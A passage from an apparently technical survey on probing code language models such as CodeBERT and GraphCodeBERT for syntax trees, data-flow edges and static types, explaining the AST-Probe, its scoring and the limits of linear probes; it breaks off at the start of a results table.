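To build a tree, Wan and colleagues used a splitting procedure from *Straight to the Tree* (Shen, Lin and colleagues, 2018), a paper on parsing English and Chinese. The procedure takes one number for each pair of neighbouring tokens, indicating how strongly the two are separated. It splits the code at the largest number, then splits each part in the same way until only single tokens remain. The result is a binary tree without labels.

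The researchers computed these numbers directly from the code model, without a probe, as either the distance between two neighbouring tokens' hidden states or the difference between their attention weights. Neighbouring tokens that attend to the same places should belong to the same part of the tree.

They compared the results with trees that ignore the code's content. A random tree splits each part at a random position, and a balanced tree splits it in the middle. A right-branching tree splits off the first token each time, and a left-branching tree splits off the last. The right-branching tree is a sensible guess for code because the longest part of a construct usually comes at the end, as the body does in an `if` statement. The scores are F1, which combines the share of predicted nodes that are correct (precision) with the share of correct nodes that were found (recall). The last column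 gives the F1 for assignments alone.

| Tree for Python code | F1 (%) | Assignments (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 16.8 | 14.3 |
| Random | 16.9 | 13.0 |
| Left-branching | 18.5 | 5.8 |
| Embedding baseline | 19.1 | 18.7 |
| Right-branching | 26.4 | 8.3 |
| CodeBERT | 45.4 | 70.5 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 51.3 | 72.9 |
| CodeBERT with right-branching bias | 50.2 | 56.1 |
| GraphCodeBERT with right-branching bias | 54.8 | 76.1 |

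The right-branching tree beats the embedding baseline, so it is the baseline to compare the models with. CodeBERT scores 19 points higher than it overall, and the gap is much larger on assignments. The last two rows come from a version that shifts the numbers to make the tree lean to the right. The shift added about 5 points for CodeBERT and 3.5 for GraphCodeBERT. Wan and colleagues conclude from this that the models only partly capture the rightward lean of code's syntax trees.

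The best trees all came from attention weights, so they are weaker evidence about hidden states than they might appear. The table also shows only the best combination of layer, attention head and distance measure for each model, whereas the fixed trees involved no such selection. The scoring method represents each node by two tokens below it and may pick one of them at random. Hernández López and colleagues add that the score is hard to interpret because it compares a real syntax tree, whose nodes can have many children, with a binary one. They suggest that hidden states did worse than attention because the distances used all 768 dimensions, and much of what those dimensions encode is unrelated to syntax.

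### From a tree to three vectors

The AST-Probe is meant to avoid these problems by learning which part of the hidden state to use, and by predicting labels as well as shape. The probe itself can only output numbers and choose between labels, so Hernández López and colleagues first convert each tree into three lists, using a method they adapted from the English parser of Shen and colleagues. Their example comes from a Python loop and has four tokens:

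```
selected = element
break
```

Tree-sitter gives these two lines the following tree:

```
block
├─ expression_statement
│  └─ assignment
│     ├─ selected
│     ├─ =
│     └─ element
└─ break_statement
   └─ break
```

The conversion needs a tree in which every inner node has exactly two children. The node `expression_statement` has only one child, so the procedure merges the node and its child into one node with a combined label. The assignment has three children, so the procedure inserts an artificial node, ∅, above the last two. The node `break_statement` contains only one token, so the procedure removes the node and attaches its label to the token.

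```
block
├─ expression_statement-assignment
│  ├─ selected
│  └─ ∅
│     ├─ =
│     └─ element
└─ break   (label: break_statement)
```

Each pair of neighbouring tokens now has a lowest common ancestor, the lowest node that contains both. The list d records the height of that node above the tokens, and the list c records its label.

| Neighbouring tokens | d | c |
|---|---|---|
| `selected`, `=` | 2 | expression_statement-assignment |
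| `=`, `element` | 1 | ∅ |
| `element`, `break` | 3 | block |

The list u has one entry per token and holds labels such as the one on `break`. In this example, u is (∅, ∅, ∅, break_statement), where ∅ means the token has no such label.

A recursive algorithm produces the lists. At each node it processes the left child, then the node itself, then the right child, and joins the results in that order. For d at the node `block`, this gives (2, 1) from the left child, 3 from the node and nothing from the right child, hence (2, 1, 3). The algorithm as printed in the AST-Probe paper has an error in the line that builds c, where it joins the right child's d instead of the right child's c. As printed, it would give c = (expression_statement-assignment, 1, block), which has a height where a label should be. The original algorithm by Shen and colleagues has the correct line, and the worked example in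 the AST-Probe paper gives the correct c.

To rebuild the tree, the algorithm first splits the code at the largest value in d, which is the 3 between `element` and `break`, and labels the top node `block`. The left part, `selected = element`, has d = (2, 1), so the algorithm splits it after `selected`, labels the node `expression_statement-assignment`, and joins the remaining two tokens under ∅. It then restores the original tree by deleting ∅ and attaching `=` and `element` directly to the node above, separating the combined label into two nodes again, and putting `break_statement` back above `break`.

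Only the order of the values in d matters. The lists (4, 2, 6) and (0.5, 0.1, 9) give the same tree as (2, 1, 3). This makes the probe's task easier because it doesn't have to predict exact heights.

### How the AST-Probe works

The probe is based on the assumption that the syntactic information lies in a subspace S of the 768-dimensional space of hidden states, that is, in a limited number of directions. Hernández López and colleagues call S the syntactic subspace. A matrix B, whose rows span S, turns each hidden state h into a shorter vector Bh, which has 128 numbers in the main experiments.

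The probe predicts d from the squared distance between neighbours:

d̂ᵢ = ‖Bhᵢ₋₁ − Bhᵢ‖²

To predict the labels, the probe learns a vector v for each possible entry of c and each possible entry of u. It predicts the entry of c whose vector has the largest dot product with the difference Bhᵢ₋₁ − Bhᵢ, and the entry of u whose vector has the largest dot product with Bhᵢ. The matrix has 98,304 weights, and each label adds 128. The probe is therefore at least six times as large as the linear classifier of Karmakar and Robbes, but still tiny compared with CodeBERT.

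Training minimises the sum of three losses and a penalty:

L = L_d + L_c + L_u + λ‖BBᵀ − I‖²

The loss for d compares all pairs of gaps between tokens:

L_d = Σᵢ,ⱼ﹥ᵢ max(0, 1 − sign(dᵢ − dⱼ)(d̂ᵢ − d̂ⱼ))

The loss for a pair is zero if the probe puts the two gaps in the right order with a margin of at least 1. Suppose the probe predicts (2.5, 0.5, 2.8) for the example, where the true d is (2, 1, 3). The order is right, so the tree will be right. The first and last values differ by only 0.3, so this pair still adds 0.7 to the loss, while the other two pairs add nothing. A loss based on squared errors would instead train the probe to predict particular heights, which isn't necessary to recover the tree.

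L_c and L_u are the usual classification losses. Each turns the dot products into probabilities with a softmax and sums −log p over the correct labels.

The penalty is zero when the rows of B have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. B is then an orthogonal projection, which keeps the part of each hidden state that lies in S, without rescaling it, and drops the rest. Hernández López and colleagues set λ to 5, a high value, to enforce this condition closely. The matrix in the structural probe of Wan and colleagues had no such restriction, so it could weight some directions more than others.

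### Scoring a predicted tree

The score counts constituents, each consisting of an inner node's label and the first and last tokens below that node. A predicted constituent is correct only if all three match. Hernández López and colleagues compare an example tree that has four constituents with a prediction that has three.

| Predicted constituent | Tokens | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| block | `selected` to `break` | yes |
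| expression_statement | `selected` to `element` | yes |
| augmented_assignment | `selected` to `element` | no |

The prediction confuses a plain assignment with one such as `c += 1`, and it lacks the `break_statement`. Two of its three constituents are correct, so precision is 2/3. It found two of the four true constituents, so recall is 2/4. F1 is then

F1 = 2 × (2/3 × 1/2) / (2/3 + 1/2) = 4/7 ≈ 0.57

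### Results in three languages

Hernández López and colleagues trained separate probes for each layer of five models, using code in Python, JavaScript and Go. One of the models, CodeBERTa, is a small six-layer model trained on the same collection of GitHub functions as CodeBERT. Both baselines are built on CodeBERT. The table shows each model's F1 at its best layer, with the layer number in brackets.

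| Model | Python | JavaScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding baseline | 0.357 | 0.366 | 0.459 |
| Untrained baseline | 0.371 (10) | 0.364 (11) | 0.469 (11) |
| CodeBERTa | 0.668 (4) | 0.646 (5) | 0.785 (4) |
| RoBERTa | 0.684 (5) | 0.658 (8) | 0.765 (5) |
| CodeT5 | 0.702 (7) | 0.671 (6) | 0.779 (8) |
| CodeBERT | 0.751 (5) | 0.719 (5) | 0.813 (5) |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.755 (4) | 0.720 (4) | 0.822 (5) |

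The two baselines are almost equal, so randomly mixing in the surrounding tokens hardly helps the probe build a tree. All the trained models score far higher. Hernández López and colleagues conclude that their probe can't learn to parse from just any vectors, and that the structure must already be present in the hidden states. The gap between the trained models and the baselines supports this, although they didn't run a control task to measure how much the probe can memorise.

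CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT differ by less than 0.01 in each language, and the researchers decline to say which is better. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that training on data flow improves a model's representation of syntax.

Scores peaked in the middle layers for all models, which agrees with the results of Wan and colleagues, though CodeBERTa fits the pattern only loosely because its best layers were the fourth and fifth of six. The pattern may not hold for newer models that generate code. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) found that accuracy on a syntax tree task was high in the early layers and recovered in the higher ones. Its explanation is that the middle layers represent the program's logic in a form that depends less on the programming language, so the upper layers have to restore the syntax to write valid code.

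### The size of the syntactic subspace

Hernández López and colleagues also varied the number of rows in B, in powers of two from 8 to 512. In every model and language, F1 rose up to 64 or 128 dimensions and then fell. They conclude that the models store syntax compactly, in 8% to 17% of the available dimensions.

The rise occurs because a few numbers can't hold the shape of a tree and dozens of labels. The fall is possible because the orthogonality penalty requires every row of the matrix to have length 1, so each extra direction enters the predicted distance at full strength, whether or not it has anything to do with syntax. Without the penalty, a larger matrix could copy the best smaller one and fill its remaining rows with zeros, so more dimensions would never make the best possible fit to the training data worse.

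In the extreme case of 768 rows, B would be a rotation or a reflection, which leaves all distances unchanged. The prediction for d would then always be ‖hᵢ₋₁ − hᵢ‖², so training could not improve the shape of the predicted tree. Wan and colleagues had tried the same comparison of complete hidden states without training, except that they didn't square the distance. With 512 rows, the probe can still choose 256 directions to leave out, but it can't reduce the influence of the other 512. Label predictions should be affected less, because the vectors v can give zero weight to any direction that doesn't help.

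Hernández López and colleagues attribute the fall to the constraint, but they report no run without it. Without the constraint, the curve would probably level off instead of falling, and it could do so at a point other than 64 or 128. Their estimate is therefore best read as the number of equally weighted directions with which this probe works best. It supports the claim that a small part of the space is enough to recover most of what the probe can recover. The other dimensions may also contain syntactic information, since nothing in the training penalises such information outside S. Training a second probe on the part of each hidden state that B removes would test this.

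### How much comes from training on code?

RoBERTa's score is the hardest result to reconcile with the view that code models learn syntax from code. In Python, CodeBERT scores 0.380 above the untrained baseline, and RoBERTa, a model for English text, scores 0.313 above it, or about 82% of CodeBERT's gain. The figure is 83% in JavaScript and 86% in Go. RoBERTa even beats CodeBERTa, which was trained on code, in Python and JavaScript, though CodeBERTa has only half as many layers.

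RoBERTa may have seen some code, however, so it is not a clean example of a model that has never seen a program. The AST-Probe paper lists RoBERTa's training data as books and the English Wikipedia, but Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, describe five corpora totaling more than 160 GB, of which books and Wikipedia make up only 16 GB. The rest is 76 GB of news, 31 GB of story-like web text, and 38 GB of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Those linked pages can include programming tutorials and discussions with code in them, and Wikipedia's articles on programming also contain code samples. Still, code can only have been a small part of RoBERTa's training.

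General skills, such as matching brackets, could account for much of the rest, and many Python keywords are English words with a related meaning. The probe then learns from its labelled snippets how these cues correspond to the nodes of a particular programming language. The untrained network scored only 0.371 with the same labels, so the labels alone are not enough.

CodeBERT's score is also harder to interpret because the model started from RoBERTa's weights and may have inherited much of its knowledge of syntax from them. The difference of 0.067 between the two models in Python measures what further training on code and documentation added to an English model, not what a model would learn from code alone.

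Feng and colleagues trained versions of CodeBERT from random weights, but they compared them only on code search, in which a model has to find the function that fits an English description. With masked language modelling as the only training task, the version that started from RoBERTa scored 0.755 and the one that started from random weights scored 0.700, on a scale where 1 means that the right function always comes first. RoBERTa, after fine-tuning for the search task, scored 0.697. Starting from RoBERTa's weights, learned from English text, clearly helped with code search. Running the AST-Probe on the same pair of models would show whether it also helps with syntax.

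### Other architectures and fine-tuned models

The AST-Probe researchers tested only transformers and left open whether a model loses syntactic information when it is trained further for a specific task. In *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code*, Wu, Verma and colleagues (2026) used simpler tests to study both a different architecture and the effect of further training. They compared a transformer called RoCoder with CodeSSM, a state space model of similar size trained on the same data. CodeSSM passes information between tokens through long learned filters instead of attention.

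The study used a method without a trained classifier, because a trained probe can itself learn part of the task. The method sorts the hidden states into clusters that don't overlap and contain one label each, then gives a new example the label of the nearest cluster. The tests measured how well this predicts whether two tokens share a parent in the syntax tree and how many steps apart they are in it, so they cover pairs of tokens and not complete trees.

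Before fine-tuning, CodeSSM represented syntax better than RoCoder, whose last layers got worse at it. CodeSSM does not use attention, so attention is not necessary for learning this kind of structure. After fine-tuning on type inference, where the model predicts the types of variables, CodeSSM lost syntactic information, especially about tokens close together in the tree, while RoCoder improved on those tokens. Fine-tuning can raise or lower a probe score, so the score describes a model only at the stage of training when it was probed.

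### What an F1 of 0.75 leaves out

The AST-Probe always returns a complete tree, but the tree usually contains errors. With CodeBERT on Python code, the probe found an average of 76.6% of the true constituents (recall), and an average of 74.0% of the constituents it predicted were correct (precision). At that recall, it would miss three or four of the about 15 inner nodes in the tree-sitter tree of `cap_value`. Hernández López and colleagues don't report how many snippets had a perfect tree.

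For comparison, the English parser of Shen and colleagues, the source of the tree conversion, reached an F1 of 91.8% on newspaper text. It used a large network trained for the task, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to a small probe. But English is also harder to parse than Python because it is ambiguous, while an ordinary Python parser gets every valid program right.

A score of 0.75 can also result from quite different kinds of errors. A single mistake in the order of d can ruin several constituents at once. Suppose the probe gets every label in the four-token example right but predicts d as (3.2, 1, 2.9), so that the first gap comes out larger than the last. The algorithm then splits the code after `selected`, and builds this tree:

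```
expression_statement
└─ assignment
   ├─ selected
   └─ block
      ├─ =
      ├─ element
      └─ break_statement
         └─ break
```

Only `break_statement` still covers the right tokens, so F1 falls to 0.25. A wrong label on one node, by contrast, usually makes only that node count as an error. If most errors are of the first kind, the hidden states may contain nearly all of the tree, and the probe may be getting only a few close decisions wrong. If most are wrong labels, the probe recovers the shape of the program but mislabels the constructs in it. The published scores combine both kinds of error, and Hernández López and colleagues leave an analysis of which parts of the tree are wrong to future work.

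The probe's own limits could also explain the missing part of the tree. It predicts the tree's shape only from neighbouring tokens, using a simple distance formula. To place the end of the `if` statement in `cap_value` correctly, the predicted distance between `limit` on line 4 and `return` on line 5 has to be larger than the distance between any neighbouring tokens inside the statement. A model might represent the end of a block elsewhere, for example in the vector of the `if` token, and this probe would miss it. F1 therefore measures how much structure is available in one particular format.

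In *CoHalLo*, Jia, Sang and colleagues (2025) used this incomplete recovery to find errors in AI-generated code. They fine-tuned CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and two similar models to recognise faulty programs, then used the AST-Probe to rebuild the syntax tree from each fine-tuned model's hidden states. They assume that fine-tuning strengthens the syntactic features that matter for recognising faults and weakens the others, so the parts of the tree that the probe still recovers should show where the fault is. Each token receives one point for every correctly recovered subtree that contains it, or 1.5 points if the subtree is a control structure such as a loop. A line's score is the sum of its tokens' points.

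With GraphCodeBERT, the highest-scoring line was faulty in 43% of cases, and at least one of the top ten was faulty in 83%. These results don't yet confirm the assumption, because long or deeply nested lines score higher for having more tokens and belonging to more subtrees, and such lines may also contain more errors. If the same scoring rule did as well with the complete tree from an ordinary parser, the result would have little to do with what the model had encoded.

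## Can a probe recover where a variable's value comes from?

GraphCodeBERT and CodeBERT scored almost the same on syntax trees. Data flow is a better test of the difference between them because GraphCodeBERT had extra training on data flow, and it scores best on some data-flow probes. But its training tasks were so similar to the probing tasks that a high score partly measures how well that training worked.

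### GraphCodeBERT's training on data flow

Guo and colleagues built the data-flow graphs automatically, using Tree-sitter to parse each function. Every occurrence of a variable becomes a node, and an assignment adds an edge from each variable on the right to the variable on the left. The model receives the function's comment, its code and a list of these nodes as one sequence. All nodes have a special position embedding that marks them as nodes but doesn't give their location in the code.

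The model receives the edges through the attention mask M. Code and comment tokens can attend to each other freely. A node can attend only to itself, to the nodes its value comes from, and to the code token it stands for. In `cap_value`, the node for the returned `y` can attend to the nodes for `y` on lines 2 and 4, but not to the one on line 3. Guo and colleagues call this graph-guided masked attention.

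Besides masked language modelling, GraphCodeBERT has two training tasks in which it has to restore missing parts of the graph. For edge prediction, the researchers pick 20% of the nodes at random and block attention along their edges. The model then estimates the probability of an edge between nodes i and j as

p = σ(hᵢ · hⱼ)

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the hidden states of the nodes and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss adds up −log p over pairs with an edge and −log(1 − p) over an equal number of pairs without one. The dot product is the same in both directions, so the task rewards knowing that two nodes are connected, but not which one supplies the value.

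Node alignment works the same way for links between nodes and code tokens. Suppose the missing link belongs to the node for the returned `y`. Four code tokens are called `y`, so the name alone doesn't identify the right one. But the node's value comes from lines 2 and 4, which is true only of the `y` in the return statement. The model can solve such cases only if the hidden states of the code tokens also contain some information about data flow.

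This second task matters for probing because the two main probing studies describe the model's input as tokenised code, without a graph. If GraphCodeBERT does well on such input, its training has changed how it processes ordinary code. GraphCodeBERT started from CodeBERT, so the gap between their results gives a rough measure of that change.

### Eight tasks from syntax to correctness

Troshin and Chirkova compared GraphCodeBERT with CodeBERT, PLBART, CodeT5, the small decoder-only model CodeGPT2 and the English model BERT. The table describes their eight tasks and gives the errors of linear probes on two of the encoders.

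| Task | What the probe predicts | Baseline | PLBART | CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token path | the route from the root of the syntax tree to a token (15 most common routes) | most common route for the same subword | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Tree depth | the depth of the syntax tree | linear function of the number of tokens | 0.87 levels | 0.87 levels |
| Undeclared variable | whether a variable is in scope | always "declared" | 4.2% | 1.4% |
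| Data-flow edge | the type of edge between two tokens, if any | most common label for the same two tokens | 16.7% | 16.1% |
| Variable name | the original name of a variable now called `var` (15 most common names) | bag of words | 18.6% | 16.2% |
| Variable misuse | whether an identifier is the wrong one | bag of words | 8.0% | 4.6% |
| Accepted submission | whether a program solved a contest problem | bag of words | 23.9% | 22.8% |
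| Readability | whether developers rated the code as readable | bag of words | 22.6% | 24.7% |

In the data-flow task, "comes from" links a use of a variable to the occurrence that set its value, and "computed from" links the left side of an assignment to the variables on the right. GraphCodeBERT had the lowest error on this task, which Troshin and Chirkova attribute to its training on edge prediction. For most models, layers 4 to 10 gave the best results.

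To create undeclared variables, the researchers find a declaration in a Java function, choose a random later point and insert a statement that prints the variable. In Java, a variable exists only within the braces around its declaration, so this code is an error:

```
if (n > 0) { int k = n; }
System.out.println(k);
```

The probe receives the vector of the printed `k` and predicts whether the variable is in scope. For the misuse task, the researchers replace an identifier with another from the same function. GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 did best on both tasks, perhaps because both were trained on tasks about variables. CodeGPT2 did worse on misuse, where the text before a variable may not be enough to reveal the mistake.

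BERT did worse than the code models on the first six tasks, but about as well on the last two. For the accepted-submission task, the researchers collected 934 Python solutions to one contest problem, 550 of which the judges had accepted. Always answering "accepted" gives an error of 41%. CodeT5 reduces this to 22.8%, but a bag of words has almost the same error. Troshin and Chirkova conclude that the models lack a deeper understanding of what code means.

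The experiment may also have been too small to detect such understanding. Four-fold cross-validation leaves about 700 programs for training, fewer than the 768 numbers in each input vector. The readability task has only 200 examples. Each vector is also an average over the whole program, so one wrong comparison sign changes it very little.

To find which parts of the code matter, the researchers altered the programs and repeated the tests on PLBART and BERT. Masking punctuation reduced performance the most on every task except the variable-name task, and it brought PLBART down to BERT's level or below. Java's punctuation includes the braces that delimit scopes and the semicolons that end statements. Masking keywords such as `for` and `if` made little difference. Renaming identifiers to `var1`, `var2` and so on had a large effect only on the variable-name task.

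The study has no untrained baseline. The closest comparison uses copies of PLBART that the researchers trained from random weights on practical tasks, such as finding defects or translating Python into Java. These copies usually did much worse on the probes than pretrained copies, and sometimes hardly beat the simple baselines. Most of what the probes find in PLBART therefore comes from pretraining.

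### What a linear probe can't do with two tokens

The results for data-flow edges have a limit that comes from the probe. A linear probe on two vectors joined end to end gives each label a score of the form

w₁·h₁ + w₂·h₂ + b

so each token adds its own amount, whatever the other token is. In `cap_value`, the `x` on line 2 comes from the parameter `x`, and the `limit` on line 3 comes from the parameter `limit`. The two crossed pairs have no edge. Let u be the amount that a use adds to the lead of "comes from" over "no edge", and let v be the amount that a parameter adds, including the constant. To label all four pairs correctly, the probe needs

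u(x) + v(x) > 0
u(limit) + v(limit) > 0
u(x) + v(limit) < 0
u(limit) + v(x) < 0

The first two lines add up to a positive number and the last two to a negative number, but both sums contain the same four terms. So no linear probe can get all four pairs right, even if the hidden states encode every edge perfectly.

A linear probe can still do fairly well overall by learning which kinds of tokens tend to have edges, which token in a pair usually comes first and how far apart the two usually are. The 83% to 84% accuracy of PLBART and CodeT5 could come entirely from such cues. Troshin and Chirkova's three-layer network can compare the two tokens' vectors, and data-flow edges were the one task on which it clearly beat the linear probe. A bilinear probe, with the score h₁ᵀAh₂, could also compare the vectors and would be much simpler than a network.

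### Dependences between statements

The probe of Ma and colleagues doesn't have this limit, because it uses a multi-layer network. The 2024 version of their study covers seven models. The four small ones are CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeT5 and UnixCoder, which can work as an encoder or a decoder. The other three are StarCoder, CodeLlama and a 770-million-parameter version of CodeT5+. The programs come from Java250 and POJ-104, collections of solutions to programming problems in Java and C/C++.

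The researchers measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient,

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

where TP and TN count the correct "yes" and "no" answers, and FP and FN count the wrong ones. A perfect probe scores 1, and guessing gives about 0. If "yes" and "no" are equally common and the probe is right on each with probability a, the coefficient is 2a − 1. A score of 0.6 then corresponds to 80% accuracy.

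Two of the tasks concern syntax. In the first, the probe predicts whether two nodes belong to the same small subtree, such as one declaration. The small models scored above 0.7 in many layers and did best in layers 2 to 4. In the second, the probe predicts a token's role, which depends on the type of its parent node. A bracket around an `if` condition has a different role from a bracket in a method call, so the token's text alone doesn't determine its role. Scores on this task mostly rose with depth, and CodeT5 peaked around layer 10.

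For the dependence tasks, the probe receives two statements and predicts whether the program's graph has an edge between them. The researchers ran it separately on control dependence, data dependence and control flow. CodeBERT scored above 0.6 on both kinds of dependence, although its training included no data-flow graphs. CodeT5 did best on both, ahead of GraphCodeBERT, so a model can score well on data dependence without GraphCodeBERT's training tasks.

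Scores were highest for control dependence and lowest for control flow. Ma and colleagues link the weakness on control flow to earlier evidence that language models struggle with tasks about running code.

The researchers also designed a task for long-range dependences, in which the probe predicts whether two statements both belong to the dependence graph. GraphCodeBERT did best on the Java programs. The first statement always belongs to the graph, so the probe only has to classify the second. A statement that prints a fixed message, like the one in the researchers' own example, is easy to recognise without following any dependence. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model tracks values over long distances.

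StarCoder, CodeLlama and CodeT5+ had no large advantage over the small models on any of these tasks. Their early layers did best on dependences, and StarCoder's scores fell sharply in its deep layers. In CodeT5+, performance dropped where the encoder ends and the decoder begins, especially on the long-range task. Ma and colleagues suggest that this is because the decoder can't attend to later tokens.

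The researchers also counted attention heads that give significantly more weight to tokens in related statements than to other tokens. For data dependence in Java, this was true of 133 of CodeBERT's 144 heads and 135 of GraphCodeBERT's, but only 23 of UnixCoder's. GraphCodeBERT's training on data flow hardly changed the count from CodeBERT's. Statements that depend on each other also share variable names and are often close together, and a head could give them more weight for either reason.

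The study's only baseline is the embedding layer. The lack of an untrained baseline and a control task matters more with a multi-layer network than with a linear probe. This network can compare the variable names in two statements even at the embedding layer, so the absolute score of 0.6 is much less informative than the rise in score from the embedding layer to the best layer.

### Could matching names be enough?

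The most serious doubt about these results is that a probe could find most edges by matching variable names. In `cap_value`, this method would find six of the eight edges. The function's nine variable occurrences also form 28 pairs without an edge, and matching names would wrongly mark only four of those as edges.

Suppose a probe predicts "comes from" whenever two variables have the same name and "no edge" otherwise. On a test sample with equal numbers of connected and unconnected pairs, chosen at random, it will be right about 80% of the time. If it also predicts "computed from" for variables on opposite sides of an assignment, its accuracy rises to about 93%. These figures are for a single five-line function, so they can't replace a baseline on real code.

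Troshin and Chirkova's baseline partly controls for name matching. It can learn that two tokens called `i` usually have a "comes from" edge, but it can't apply the same rule to names that are missing from the training data. Their renaming experiment doesn't rule out name matching either, because tokens that shared a name still share one after consistent renaming.

Name matching finds nearly every data dependence between statements, because the value passes through a variable that usually appears in both. Pointers and references to objects are the main exceptions. How many false alarms it produces depends on the program. All six pairs of lines from 2 to 5 in `cap_value` share the name `y`, but only three are dependences. In a longer program, two random statements often have no variable in common, so name matching would do much better.

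An example from Ma and colleagues suggests that identical names are easy to detect in hidden states. They measured distances in CodeBERT between three tokens in a short function: `a` and `b` in a condition, and `a` in a return statement. The two `a` tokens were closer together (65.78) than the `a` and `b` in the condition (85.45), although the `a` and `b` are closer in the syntax tree. They use this to argue against probes that rely on distance. A structural probe can avoid the problem by learning which directions to ignore, but a data-flow probe can benefit from the similarity between tokens with the same name.

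Name matching fails when a program assigns a variable more than once. The returned `y` in `cap_value` shares its name with three earlier occurrences, and only two of them supply its value. Adding an `else` branch changes which ones:

```
1   def cap_value(x: int, limit: int):
2       y = x
3       if y > limit:
4           y = limit
5       else:
6           y = x
7       return y
```

The function still returns the same values, but the `y` on line 2 is no longer a source of the returned `y`, because both branches replace it.

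| Earlier `y` | Source in the original? | Source with `else`? |
|---|---|---|
| line 2 | yes | no |
| line 3 | no | no |
| line 4 | yes | yes |
| line 6 | does not exist | yes |

Matching names gives "yes" in every case. Choosing the most recent assignment finds only line 4 in the original and only line 6 in the new version. A probe needs information about the branches to get both programs right.

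None of the data-flow probing studies reports a separate score for such cases. In *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*, Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024) found that "no edge" was the hardest label. For GraphCodeBERT, accuracy was 0.71 on that label, compared with 0.94 and 0.93 on the two types of edge. A probe that matched names would produce this pattern if many unconnected pairs had the same name, but the published scores don't separate those pairs from the rest.

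The undeclared-variable task provides the best existing evidence against pure name matching. The printed variable always has an earlier declaration with the same name, whether or not it is in scope, so a match gives no information about the answer, but CodeT5's error was only 1.4%. However, the baseline is weak because it always gives the same answer. A variable is also more likely to be out of scope if it was declared far from where it is printed, so distance alone could explain part of the result.

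### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Wu and colleagues tested data-flow edges over longer distances in their comparison of CodeSSM and RoCoder. CodeSSM was most accurate on programs of 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, although it was trained on inputs of only 256 tokens. Memory limits prevented them from testing RoCoder at that length. Their two examples of long edges connect two occurrences of `start_time` that are 1,099 tokens apart and two occurrences of `positions` that are 1,486 tokens apart. `start_time` occurs only twice in its function, so matching the name is enough to find the edge.

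Small transformers trained on artificial programs show more clearly what a model can learn. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, used programs with 16 assignments, such as `k = 2`, `j = k` and `w = j`, followed by a question about one variable. Finding the answer could take up to four steps, and other assignments were distractors. The model first learned to give the number from one of the first two lines, which raised its accuracy from 12% to 56%. Later it learned to follow the chain of assignments, and its accuracy rose above 99.9%.

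The researchers then replaced individual hidden states with those from a program whose chain began with a different number. In most cases, the replacements that changed the model's answer lay along the correct chain of assignments. A transformer can therefore learn to trace values through several variables, at least when it is trained only on this task. These programs have no branches, so a variable never has two possible sources.

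Each step of such a chain can be a name match. *Assign and Add* (2026) examines a small transformer that looks up the values of variables and adds them. In its second layer, the attention score between two variables is highest exactly when their names are equal. Matching names is a correct way to find a variable's value if the program assigns each variable only once. Name matching may therefore be part of how models resolve variables, as well as a shortcut for probes.

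*Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) comes closest to a test with paired programs. It concerns the role of a variable, such as holding the most recent value in a series, and its probes had to distinguish programs before and after an edit. At one of the layers tested, accuracy was 0.495 to 0.594 when the probe used the variable's hidden state, but 0.790 to 0.915 when it used the hidden state at the end of the statement. In an assignment, the variable comes before the expression that determines its role, so a decoder-only model hasn't processed that expression when it computes the variable's hidden state. A data-flow probe on such a model can fail for the same reason if it uses the wrong token.

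Researchers can also prompt a model to write out the data flow instead of probing its hidden states, as in *Do Code LLMs Do Static Analysis?* (2025). Probes still need to be tested on paired programs like the two versions of `cap_value`, with controls for names. Gorgone and Carcassi (2026) already use such controls to study types in *TypeProbe*. They randomise the identifiers, test the probe on misleading names and report selectivity.

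## Do code models represent static types?

Code models do represent simple types in simple programs, but the evidence is much thinner than it is for syntax. Gorgone and Carcassi, who published the main direct probing study in 2026, knew of no earlier interpretability work on code models that targeted formal types. Their study covers two models, eight types and short generated programs. An older probing task with "type" in its name actually tests spelling. The rest of the evidence comes mainly from an experiment in which researchers edited programs until models predicted the wrong type, then corrected the predictions by changing the models' hidden states.

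### Why types are harder than trees

The following function adds up the lengths of some words.

```
1   def total_length(words: list[str]):
2       count = 0
3       for word in words:
4           count = count + len(word)
5       return count
```

A type checker finds the type of `count` on line 5 by combining three facts: the `0` on line 2 is an `int`, `len` returns an `int`, and the sum of two `int` values is an `int`. For the call to `len`, it applies the general rule that if a function f turns values of type A into values of type B, and a has type A, then f(a) has type B.

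The syntax tree does not contain the result of this reasoning. If line 4 used `float`, which converts each word to a decimal number, instead of `len`, one leaf of the tree would change but not its shape. The function, however, would then return a `float` whenever the list isn't empty. A parser needs only the text of the function, but a type checker also needs the return types of `len` and `float`, and in a real project such functions may be declared in another file.

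He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F*, compare type inference to a proof in which the types of the called functions are the assumptions. They tested the outputs of 64 language models on 188 functions from the standard library of Haskell, a language with strict typing rules. Each prompt contained a function's code and the types of everything it calls, and the model had to give the function's type. In a second version, meaningless labels such as `f1` and `T1` replaced the names of functions and types. The best model on this version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 55.85% right. Models have improved a great deal since, so the score is a poor guide to current ones, but the same method can be used to test whether a model can apply typing rules without the help of names.

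In ordinary code, a variable's name is a strong clue to its type. Programmers usually call a variable `count` because it holds a whole number, so a model could guess `int` from the name without looking at lines 2 and 4. It would then still guess `int` after the change from `len` to `float`, which makes that answer wrong.

How much a model needs names to infer types depends on the surrounding code. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) gave models the same programs with informative names, with placeholders such as `var0`, and with names from unrelated code. On tasks such as summarising and searching code, performance generally fell as the names got worse, and the outputs often reflected the misleading names. In a separate test on type inference, names mattered less when the surrounding code determined the type.

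### What the early "type" probes measured

Karmakar and Robbes (2021) used linear probes on four tasks involving Java methods, with 10,000 examples per task. The third task concerns cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of independent paths through a method. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Guessing | BERT | CodeBERT | CodeBERTa | GraphCodeBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
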